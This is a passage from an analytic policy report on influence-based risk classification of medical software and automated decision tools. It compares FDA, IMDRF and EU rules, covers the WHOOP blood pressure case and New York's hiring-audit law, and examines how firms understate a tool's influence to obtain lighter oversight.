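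1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the intent is not for them to rely primarily on the software.

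The first two criteria concern what goes into the software, and the other two limit its influence. None of them is based on how sick the patient is, and Congress instead addressed the stakes through exceptions. Software that meets the criteria for the highest American device class cannot use the exemption, and the health secretary can withdraw the exemption from any function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

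A developer benefits more from meeting all four criteria than from being placed in the lowest cell of the matrix. A function that meets the criteria is not a medical device, however many patients it affects, while a Category I program still is one. The fourth criterion depends on what the developer intends, so the American exemption, like the matrix, relies on the developer's own statement of how much the software influences decisions.

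### The matrix enters and leaves American policy

The FDA had to explain what counts as supporting a professional's decision, and it took three attempts. *FDA changes direction in final CDS guidance*, by the law firm Akin Gump, traces them from drafts in 2017 and 2019 to the final guidance in 2022.

The 2019 draft based the exemption on the matrix. Software that informed clinical management could qualify, but software that drove management, or that treated or diagnosed, remained a device. The FDA also planned enforcement discretion (a stated choice not to enforce rules that still legally apply) for some software in the lowest-risk cells.

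This combination was confusing because the law and the matrix sort products by different features and could conflict. A program that measures a harmless mole in a photograph, for a doctor to review next year, belongs in the lowest cell of the matrix, but it is a device under the first legal criterion because it analyses a medical image. Software that lists chemotherapy options can pass all four criteria, and so not count as a device, even though the patient may die of the disease. A developer had to work through the statute, then the matrix, then the FDA's plans for enforcement.

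The FDA's final guidance in 2022 dropped the matrix and the planned leniency. Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson quoted in Software to predict risk of sepsis, stroke* describes the biggest change, which was that the FDA would now regulate as devices some predictive tools whose status had been unclear. This was a reasonable response to products such as the error-prone Epic Sepsis Model. But the FDA also gave up a way to regulate a score for a minor illness less strictly than a score for sepsis.

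### One recommendation instead of a list

The FDA loosened its policy in January 2026. It still holds that software fails the third criterion if it gives a specific diagnosis or treatment directive instead of a set of options. But the agency now intends not to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a program that recommends a particular antibiotic and one that assigns patients with chronic back pain to either conservative treatment or a surgeon. These functions are still legally devices, so the agency could resume enforcement without asking Congress.

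The reason for the change is sensible. If a patient has only one suitable treatment, adding four unsuitable ones to the screen would satisfy the old policy without helping anyone. But the software may be what determines that there is only one. Another of the FDA's examples is a program that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Suppose it does so whenever it calculates that the combined chance of all other diagnoses is below 5%. Even if its probabilities are accurate, nearly 500 of every 10,000 patients who get a single diagnosis could have something else, and their doctors would see no alternative to investigate.

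It is also doubtful that a list has less influence than a single answer. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed a wrong model far more often when it gave a list than when it gave a plain answer. One experiment isn't conclusive, but given this result, the FDA has little reason to measure influence by the number of options.

### Three versions of a heart risk score

Another of the FDA's examples predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It qualifies for enforcement discretion. Two variants with the same basic function do not, and officials explained why at a town hall in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026):

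- A version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours fails the fourth criterion, because the doctor would not have enough time to consider the basis for the recommendation.
- A version that also uses genomic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation fails the first and second criteria.

The variants raise different terms in the formula for expected harm. The 24-hour version has more influence, because a doctor with only hours to act is less likely to catch a wrong score. The genomic version mainly raises the chance of error, because the relevance of its data is unknown. Under N12, the 24-hour version would probably move to a higher category because its situation is more urgent, but the genomic version would stay where it was. Unlike the matrix, the American criteria account for the genomic version's added risk.

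The January guidance also moved time pressure and automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth, and the FDA reissued the document on 29 January partly to delete leftover references. The move has a practical effect because the FDA exercises enforcement discretion only for failures of the third criterion. If time pressure had stayed there, a developer could have argued that an urgent program with one appropriate answer deserved the same leniency as a non-urgent one.

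The border is still vague. Officials at the FDA town hall said that some functions that predict harm within 24 hours could fall outside the definition of a device, and that use in acute care does not by itself make a function a device. This depends on how long the doctor has to decide, which the developer has to estimate. The FDA and IMDRF disagree even about insulin calculators. The FDA regulates one almost identical to IMDRF's Category II example and considers the decision about a mealtime dose time-critical, but IMDRF did not rate the situation as urgent. The FDA's view is better because the patient is about to inject the dose.

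People may also fail to check an output even when they have time. The British calculator QRISK2 produces the same kind of score as the example the FDA treats leniently, and doctors using it did not have to decide within 24 hours, yet its errors may have gone unnoticed for years.

### What counts as a chance to review

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language how the software works, what data it uses and how well it performed in testing. The software should also alert the doctor when a patient's data are missing or unexpected.

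Two of the agency's examples show how much this documentation can matter. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It is exempt because it supplies the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and explains the ranking. Another program ranks approved depression treatments by the same general method but supplies neither the full reports nor the closest matches, so the FDA regulates it as a device. A bad ranking from the exempt cancer program could easily do more harm.

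The distinction would be fair if the documents made doctors much better at rejecting wrong rankings. The FDA assumes that the intended user has enough time and training to assess the studies, but it does not generally require evidence that users do so. It says that some developers may need usability testing, though officials said at the town hall that they had no specific recommendations on what kind. They also said that software built on a large language model may pass if it lets users review its output independently well enough. Doctors in the CORA study often thought that a cited source supported a wrong answer, so supplying sources is weak evidence that doctors really check the output. Testing whether they catch planted errors would give better evidence.

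### Whether input type is a fair proxy

Much American regulation of medical software now depends on the data that enter a program. One argument for this approach is that a regulator can verify whether a program processes a scan, while judging whether it "informs" or "drives" a decision requires interpretation.

The type of input can also be a reasonable guide to how much a program influences a decision. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that drafts a summary and a recommended diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, but it regulates a version that analyses the image itself. In the first case, a specialist has already looked at the scan, so the doctor has evidence that did not come from the software. In the second, the software's analysis of the scan may be the only one available.

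The proxy is a much worse guide to stakes. Software that diagnoses a sinus infection from the sound of a cough is a device because it analyses a signal, while the chemotherapy ranking is exempt because it uses medical records and published studies. Images also aren't always harder to check. If Sánchez is right, a marked spot on a scan is easier to check than a diagnosis.

The distinction between a measurement and a pattern also causes problems. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but it treats repeated readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern, and software that analyses them as a device. Hourly heart rate and oxygen readings also form a pattern, while vital signs taken at separate appointments generally do not. The agency acknowledges that these cases lie on a continuum. The distinction is somewhat related to risk, because more frequent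 readings often mean that a patient is in danger and staff must act quickly. But frequent readings can also make a program more accurate, so a developer who uses fewer of them to avoid device regulation may produce a worse product.

Input type is most useful for indicating whether a person has already interpreted the evidence. The FDA would still need to assess the stakes separately, as it tried to do in 2019.

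### Europe's Rule 11

The EU put its version of the matrix into law with the Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021 and has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Developers of software in Class I, the lowest, can generally certify it themselves. From Class IIa upward, an independent organization called a notified body must assess the product before sale.

Rule 11 of the regulation assigns software to these classes. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if such a decision may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if the decision may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health. Separate provisions cover software that monitors the body, and all other software is in Class I.

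Read literally, the rule sorts decision software by stakes alone. It asks how bad the decision could be, with no lower class for software that contributes only a little to it. Influence enters through the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), known as MDCG 2019-11. The group consists of representatives of the member states. It explains that Rule 11 was meant to mirror the IMDRF framework, and it maps the matrix onto the classes as follows:

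| What the output does | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives clinical management | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Informs clinical management | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Six of the nine cells are in Class IIa. For a non-serious condition, software gets the same class at every level of influence. For a serious one, only treating or diagnosing raises the class. Critical situations are the only ones where each increase in influence raises the class. The class also doesn't always reflect the stakes, since software that only informs is in Class IIa whether the patient has hay fever or cancer. In the earlier invented example with unequal steps, the Class IIa cells would range from 1 to 10,000.

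The group notes that its table leaves out Class I, so the table lacks the most important border, the one above which a notified body must assess the software. Decision software therefore needs that assessment however low its influence or the stakes. Some software does reach Class I by another route, including an app that shows a woman her fertile days to help her conceive. An app for contraception, which could make much the same calculation, is in Class IIb under a different rule. That difference is reasonable, because a wrong answer from the first app delays a pregnancy, while a wrong answer from the second causes an unwanted one.

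Influence has a larger effect on a device's class outside Rule 11. The Medical Device Coordination Group describes cognitive therapy software that adapts a patient's depression treatment using its own diagnostic feedback. Rule 22, which covers closed-loop systems, puts this software in Class III. If a specialist instead chooses the therapy based on the software's output, the software drops two classes, to IIa. This is a generous reduction for human review, given how often doctors accept wrong advice.

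The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Rule 11 means. The group puts software that ranks chemotherapy options in Class IIa because the software only informs care for a critical disease. A court that read the rule literally could put the same software in Class III, because a bad choice of chemotherapy may cause death. The European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced a revision of the guidance that June, but OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* reports that the revision left the structure of Rule 11 unchanged.

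### The plan to rewrite Rule 11

The class matters so much because notified bodies are scarce. The European Commission says there were very few when the regulation took effect, which created bottlenecks. There were 51 by December 2025, but the Commission had already extended the deadlines for existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028. It concluded that several requirements were out of proportion to the risks. Johner Institute, a consultancy, had warned that Rule 11 could further undermine Europe's capacity to innovate.

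On 16 December 2025, the Commission therefore proposed rewriting the rule. A Commission official said the aim was to match classes better to clinical risk and avoid placing software in too high a class, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. *A forensic dissection of revised classification Rule 11*, by the law firm Bristows, finds that the new text follows the IMDRF framework more closely. The proposal would replace the present rule's three parts with one, which covers software that provides a "clinical benefit" for a listed medical purpose. Software outside the rule would be in Class I.

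Readers disagree about what this would do:

- deGRANDSON's *Most SaMD to be reclassified as MDR Class 1*, from a consultancy, predicts that the vast majority of products would fall to Class I. Software would start there and move up only for certain combinations of severity and significance.
- Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) expects lower classes for some software.
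- Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and concludes that almost all medical software would remain at least in Class IIa.

The first and last of these predictions cannot both be right, and whether thousands of products need outside assessment depends on which one is. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* argues that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation, which probably explains the disagreement. COCIR is a trade association with an interest in light rules, but the conflicting predictions support its complaint. It proposes a simpler rule that would still consider the patient's situation but drop the phrase about clinical benefit. Moving closer to the matrix would let the software's influence on decisions affect its classification in more cases. That is an improvement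 in principle, but more classifications would then depend on the words that IMDRF itself had trouble applying.

The proposal is not yet law. Parliament's public health committee has adopted its position (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*), which largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (Redacción Médica, 2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote on the reform in December. Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council, which represents the member states (European Parliament, 2025), so the current Rule 11 applies until both agree.

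### The same products under three sets of rules

Regulators agreed closely on the stroke software but differed widely on the chemotherapy ranking. The European group supplied the IMDRF category for the ranking.

| | Analyses images to identify the type of stroke | Ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| N12 | Category IV | Category II |
| United States | Device; fails criteria 1, 2 and 3 | Exempt if it meets all four criteria |
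| European Union | Class III | Class IIa |

The IMDRF, the EU and the FDA all put the stroke software under strict control, but for different reasons. The IMDRF and the EU do so because the situation is critical and the output is diagnostic. The FDA does so because the software analyzes an image and gives a specific diagnosis, and would regulate it even if the condition were trivial.

The EU requires an independent assessment of the chemotherapy-ranking software before sale, while the United States may require no device review. The EU's requirement is easier to defend because a bad ranking could deprive a patient of months of effective treatment, and a busy oncologist may not read the studies behind it. The American approach saves developers time and money and may get useful software to doctors sooner, but it relies heavily on doctors to check the rankings, and nobody has to measure whether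 they do.

Supporters can still argue that the matrix provides a shared vocabulary. The Medical Device Coordination Group says its table can give developers useful indications of which class applies. The FDA no longer uses the matrix to decide which decision support is exempt, but it refers readers to N12 for more on risk categories and lists IMDRF's document on clinical evaluation among its existing policies. A company can describe a product's role and the patient's situation once, then use that description as a starting point in several countries.

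All twelve IMDRF members report following N12 fully or in part, but this can mean anything from a reference in American guidance to a classification table in Europe. This is much less than a common system of oversight. Finland's regulator, Fimea, directs developers to Rule 11 and the European guidance. It also explains that software that drives a hardware device generally takes the device's class. N12 leaves out this kind of software, and IMDRF's 2025 supplement includes it but doesn't give it a category.

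The vocabulary works reasonably well for describing a product to a regulator who will then examine it. It works less well for deciding whether a regulator examines the product at all, because a developer can avoid months of assessment by replacing "drives" with "informs".

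## How developers and users lower their classification

Replacing "drives" with "informs" is sometimes honest. Suppose a program shows a doctor photographs of a mole along with a verdict, "malignant" or "benign", and its developer wants a lower tier. The developer has three ways to get one:

- Redesign the program by removing the verdict and leaving the photographs, so that it has less influence and belongs in a lower tier.
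- Relabel it by keeping the verdict and calling it an aid to the doctor's own diagnosis. That may be true, but nothing changes for the patient.
- Lie by telling the regulator that the program shows no verdict.

A regulator should welcome redesign and punish lies. Relabeling is harder to handle because the developer has said nothing false. A developer could submit the same written statement in all three cases, so a regulator who reads only the statement cannot tell them apart.

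Basing the tier on declared influence encourages developers to understate that influence, because they write the statement, know the product best and save months of assessment if the tier is low. Patients bear most of the risk if the tier is wrong. Users can have the same incentive when, for example, a law covers a hiring tool only if employers rely on it heavily and each employer describes its own reliance.

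Asking the regulator first can put an honest company at a disadvantage. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that small, cautious companies used to ask the FDA about products much like those large technology companies already sold without review. The FDA told the small companies that their products were medical devices.

### Verbs, reviewers and extra options

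The cheapest method is to change a verb, such as writing "aid" in place of "diagnose", as with the skin-lesion programs.

A developer can also add a disclaimer that a qualified professional must make the decision. The disclaimer lowers the program's actual influence only if it changes what users do. Suppose 80% of doctors accept a program's wrong answers without the disclaimer and 79% accept them with it. The disclaimer then barely protects patients, though it may greatly improve the developer's legal position. A developer who wants a disclaimer to count toward a lower classification could show it to half of a test group and compare how often each half accepts wrong answers.

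Adding a nominal reviewer costs money, but it can lower a system's classification substantially. European guidance puts adaptive software for depression two classes lower if a specialist chooses the therapy. If a company's software rejects 300 job applicants and a recruiter has an hour to approve the rejections, the recruiter has 12 seconds for each person, yet the company can truthfully say that a human made every decision.

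Developers could get around the FDA's 2022 policy on single recommendations by adding extra options. For example, a developer whose program strongly favors one drug could have added two poor alternatives in small type at the bottom of the screen. The FDA's new leniency removes much of the reason to do this. However, ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not defined when only one option is clinically appropriate, so a developer can now gain by arguing that the alternatives are not appropriate.

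Developers can lower their classification by splitting a product into functions, because each module keeps its own category. Suppose one module calculates a patient's risk of sepsis and another sorts the ward's patient list by that number. The first developer can say it supplies a score, and the second can say it only sorts a list, but together the modules determine whom the nurse sees first. Splitting is fair when the functions really are separate, since a faulty step counter should not subject a whole watch to medical review, but it is unfair when one function's output feeds the other or when users combine the two in a single decision.

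The last method is to claim that a product is for wellness rather than medicine. This can exempt the product from medical regulation entirely, and one American company has tested the limits of this argument.

### The WHOOP blood pressure case

WHOOP sells a fitness band that tracks sleep and exercise. In 2025 it was offering a feature called Blood Pressure Insights without FDA clearance. According to SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, users calibrate the feature once with an ordinary blood pressure cuff, and it then estimates their blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow patterns recorded during sleep. WHOOP trained its model on more than 32,000 nights of sleep from over 11,000 members.

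WHOOP argued that the feature was not a medical device because it helped people understand how their bodies respond to daily life and did not diagnose anything. It relied on another of the five exemptions that Congress created in 2016, the one for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease.

FDA officials met the company twice in May 2025 and were not persuaded. On 14 July they sent a warning letter, FDA's *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), which threatened seizure, an injunction or fines. Under American rules, a company's words are only one sign of a product's intended use. Its design and the circumstances of its distribution also count, and the FDA used all of these:

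- A blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the label says.
- The feature put each reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge that marked a target range.
- WHOOP's website advertised "medical-grade health & performance insights".
- Some people were already using the feature to monitor their high blood pressure, which the FDA took as proof that the disclaimers did not work.

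The FDA added that the feature would not qualify for its lenient wellness policy even if the claims were only about wellness, because a wrong reading is dangerous. Someone with high blood pressure might be reassured by a falsely low reading. If a doctor then measured a high one, both doctor and patient might blame nerves about being in the clinic. Treatment could come late or never, and high blood pressure often has no symptoms.

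The FDA was trying to regulate the feature by its likely influence instead of its declared influence. The design was good evidence of likely influence, since a colored target range tells users whether to worry. The evidence about use was weaker, because the FDA did not say how many people relied on the feature or whether any had delayed treatment. The weakest part of its argument was the phrase "inherently associated". Gonzalez and Newberger wrote that the FDA had created the concept "out of nowhere", and its limits are unclear. Heart rate is also associated with disease, yet Apple, Garmin and Google have long sold watches that measure it without regulation.

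The politics did not favor the FDA either. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger note in *Blood Pressure Rising* (2025) that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had told a House committee weeks earlier that he wanted all Americans to use wearables, and had named WHOOP among them. In August the company refused to disable its blood pressure feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

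### The 2026 wellness guidance

The FDA changed its position on 6 January 2026 in new guidance, FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which it issued without asking for public comment. It may now treat a product that estimates blood pressure, blood glucose or similar measurements as a wellness product if the output is solely for wellness uses and the product meets six conditions:

1. It is non-invasive and not implanted.
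2. Its technology does not need specific regulatory controls to be safe.
3. Its maker does not intend it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease.
4. Its maker does not intend it to replace an authorized device.
5. It does not prompt or guide specific clinical action.
6. It does not show values that mimic clinical ones unless someone has validated them, for example through the manufacturer's own tests.

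Gonzalez and Newberger conclude that this "guts" the warning letter. A blood pressure estimate by itself no longer makes a product a medical device, and the maker may display ranges and trends. On 17 June the FDA closed the case. In *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), the agency cited the new guidance and the company's changes to the product and its labeling, and said it did not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature "as modified". The letter does not describe the changes, so it is unclear whether WHOOP made the product safer or only worded its labeling more carefully.

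The validation condition is a safeguard because it addresses the error rate. But the FDA also stated that it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to see whether they are devices, so no official has to review the tests before sale. The danger the FDA described in 2025 remains, because a falsely low reading is just as reassuring on a product with a wellness label.

The rules on wording may even make a product less safe. A wellness product can suggest that a user see a health professional, but it cannot call the reading abnormal or mention a clinical threshold. If a reading is dangerously high, a cleared device could tell the user so, while a wellness product could only suggest a check-up without giving the reason, and some users will ignore that suggestion.

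Glucose monitors fall under a similar rule. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a wearable that estimates blood glucose can count as a wellness product if its maker warns people with diabetes or pre-diabetes not to use it. That warning does not help people whose condition is undiagnosed. The FDA does not consider a wearable with tiny needles low-risk, whatever its maker claims. The needles add some physical risk, but a wrong reading is equally misleading without them. Here the FDA has partly returned to the older focus on physical harm that the matrix was meant to correct.

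The wording of a product's claims also affects how secure its exemption is. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that software with a pure lifestyle claim falls outside the legal definition of a device. If the maker also claims that a healthy lifestyle helps reduce the risk of a chronic disease, the exemption depends on enforcement discretion, which a future FDA could withdraw. According to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), the guidance makes advertising and labeling decisive. That is close to the declared-influence test the FDA had tried to avoid in its warning letter.

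### A hiring law that employers apply to themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves even more to the regulated party. It covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must notify candidates, have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences by sex and race, and publish a summary of the results.

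The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer does one of three things with the tool's score or ranking:

- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including a person's judgment

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that screening counts as a decision and that the employer, not the software vendor, is responsible for the audit. The rules do not cover a tool that searches a bank of résumés and invites people to apply, because those people are not yet candidates. An employer could therefore do its most important sorting before anyone applies.

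The test of weight is easy to get around. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, and experience and education 30% each, can escape the law by changing the weights to 33% for the tool, 34% for experience and 33% for education. The tool can still decide nearly everything, because a score's influence depends on how much it varies as well as on its official weight. Suppose all the applicants get 9 or 10 out of 10 for experience and for education, while the tool's scores run from 1 to 10. Under the new weights, experience can separate two applicants by at most 0.34 points and education by 0.33, while the tool can separate them by 2.97.

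Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* advises that employers can properly consider themselves not covered by the law if human managers play the predominant role. An influence test should allow this when managers really do play that role, because two employers may use the same software differently, and the one that relies on it less deserves a lighter duty. But nobody outside a company can see how much it relies on the software.

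### Why a missing notice proves nothing

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, measured how many employers had published audits or notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents from 391 employers. They searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer, but did not apply for jobs.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
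|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without such jobs at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. The low numbers could reflect widespread noncompliance, or most employers could have been exempt. An employer with no visible documents might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might never have heard of the law. It might still be waiting for an auditor. It might have legally emailed its notice to applicants, where the students could not have seen it. It might also have hidden its audit on an obscure page or kept an unfavorable one secret.

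Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance. The 18 audits don't establish a compliance rate, because the number of employers that used covered tools is unknown. The rate would be 90% if 20 of the employers used them and 6% if 300 did. The count of 18 may also be too high, because some cautious employers may publish audits that the law does not require. One employer posted its audit beneath a long disclaimer saying that, in its view, the law did not cover its tool.

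Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and the researchers had no power to check. Some employers stated on their websites that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools, but that alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that outweighs every other factor. One company replied that it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs, which is a lawful change of conduct rather than a relabeling.

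Some employers appear to hide bad results. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8, and American agencies generally treat anything lower as evidence of possible discrimination. Of the 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people in the audit industry described many tools on the market as falling short, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a bad ratio, but publishing the ratio could help an applicant sue.

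A later, wider search found more audits but still lacked the denominator needed to calculate a violation rate. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although according to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software. Such software often, but not always, includes automated scoring, so the gap between 2% and 98% is not a violation rate either.

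### The comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The staff also made test complaint calls to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

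All 32 companies had already published audits, so the 17 potential violations came from employers that had admitted using such tools or had at least acted as if they were covered. The review did not include employers that had declared themselves exempt, which is where gaming would be found.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But it relied mainly on complaints, and it asks people who complain to name the tool, which few rejected applicants could do. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. The recommendations it refused included looking for violations without waiting for a complaint and finding out why complaints were so rare. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely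 used it.

Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division, and that automated decisions are among its priorities. More investigators would help, but they would still need a way to find the employers that claim to be exempt.

### Firms that accept more oversight

Not every firm wants the lowest tier. WHOOP obtained FDA clearance for a feature that records the heart's electrical activity, even as it fought to keep its blood pressure feature out of review. A month after Local Law 144 took effect, Wright and colleagues had found five audits from software vendors, even though the law does not cover vendors. They may have hoped to reassure the employers who buy their products.

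This is modest evidence, because WHOOP may have had no wellness route for its heart feature, and an audit that a vendor chooses to publish is likely to be favorable. WHOOP also called one of its bands "MG", for medical grade, which suggests it valued medical credibility even where it lacked clearance. Payment could be a stronger motive. If insurers paid only for cleared devices, some developers would seek clearance they could have avoided, but neither the WHOOP case nor the New York law tests this.

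### Four remedies and their costs

A regulator could judge products by **foreseeable use**, as the FDA tried to do with WHOOP. This is the best answer to relabeling, because the regulator could still consider a verdict or colored gauge that came with a disclaimer. But developers would face uncertainty, since almost any health measurement could affect a medical decision and they would be responsible for uses they had advised against. They might also avoid studying their customers for fear of discovering such uses. A narrower rule would count only what the screen shows and any use found to be common in a survey after release, which the developer would have to pay for.

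Registration would make exemption claims visible. Every employer above a certain size would file its audit, a statement that it uses no such tool, or a signed explanation of why its tool is exempt. Failing to file would then be a violation. If 10,000 employers each spent an hour a year on the form, much of that time would come from firms with nothing to hide. The city would also need a public database, which it did not have even for audits when Gerchick and colleagues searched. Registration would give inspectors a list to sample from and a named person to question, though the claims could still be false.

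**Audits of actual influence** could check that sample. Planting errors or hiding advice at random gives the best evidence, but hiring software's logs may provide evidence that is easier to collect. If recruiters never opened the applications the software ranked lowest, the employer relied on the tool alone to reject those people. Employers could respond by telling recruiters to open every file briefly, so auditors would need to check how long recruiters spent on each one. Auditors would also need technical skill. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the department she then led was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed.

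Penalties deter evasion only in proportion to the chance of getting caught. Local Law 144 allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If complying costs an employer $20,000, hiding the tool is cheaper unless the chance of the full fine is at least about 4%. If publishing a bad audit would also expose the employer to an expected $200,000 in discrimination claims, that chance has to reach about 40%, which an agency that waits for complaints is unlikely to achieve.

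Raising the fine when the definitions are vague would lead honest firms to overclassify their products or withdraw useful tools, so the largest fines should be for statements that the firm knew to be false. A firm that asks for a ruling and discloses the facts should face no fine for an honest mistake. Registration should come first, because it is inexpensive and because a regulator cannot punish a firm for falsely claiming an exemption unless the firm is required to state its claim.

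## Tests of influence in general AI law

The EU's AI Act includes a registration duty of this kind, under which a developer who claims that a high-stakes product has too little influence to matter must put the claim on record. Laws on automated decisions outside medicine generally rest on the same two ideas as the medical matrix, usually as a list of high-stakes domains and a threshold of influence. But most have no middle levels. A system just below the threshold is subject to none of the duties that apply just above it, so the exact wording of the threshold matters a great deal.

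| Law or policy | High stakes | Threshold of influence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Listed uses in eight areas | "materially influencing the outcome of decision making" | In force, but duties for listed uses start on 2 December 2027 |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Legal or similarly significant effects | "based solely on automated processing" | Has applied since 2018 |
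| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Seven domains | "non-de minimis factor" that affects the outcome | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy rules | Five domains | "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| US federal agencies | Significant effects on rights or safety | "principal basis" for a decision or action | Policy dates from April 2025 |
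| Canadian federal departments | Points for impact and other risks | None, though full automation adds points | Mandatory |

### Europe's exemption for minor roles

Under the AI Act, a system with a listed use, such as hiring or credit scoring, is high-risk by default. Article 6(3) lets it escape if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard sets out four conditions, any one of which is enough. The developer must intend the system to do one of the following:

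- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type
- improve the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating documents

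The last condition is the loosest. A program that summarizes a benefit claimant's file for an official might count as preparation even if it left out the one document that proved the claim, as the medical summary left out an allergy.

The exemption does not cover profiling. A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it automatically processes personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their finances, reliability or behavior. Most scores and rankings of people fit that description, so the influence threshold matters mainly for tools that handle paperwork. This blocks the easiest way to avoid the law, which is to add a reviewer, because the score is still a profile. The drawback is that companies have the same duties for a score with almost no weight in a decision as for one that settles it.

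A developer who relies on the exemption must document a self-assessment before releasing the system, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains, and must register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU technology laws. The final version, adopted on 29 June 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, changed the duty but kept it. Registration gives regulators a list of exemption claims, which New York City doesn't have for its hiring law. But a developer who decides that its product has no listed use doesn't have to register anything.

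The omnibus mainly changed the timetable. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the rules for listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the original date as 2 August 2026, so developers have 16 more months to comply.

The European Commission also published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026. They address two of the tactics that developers use to lower a classification:

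- **Adding a reviewer.** Human involvement cannot by itself keep a system out of the high-risk class, because the class depends on intended purpose. The law firm Freshfields notes that it may still help a developer argue that the system has only a limited or preparatory role.
- **Splitting a product.** If the joint outputs of several systems materially influence a decision about a person, regulators should assess them as one system. The exemption is then unavailable, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas.

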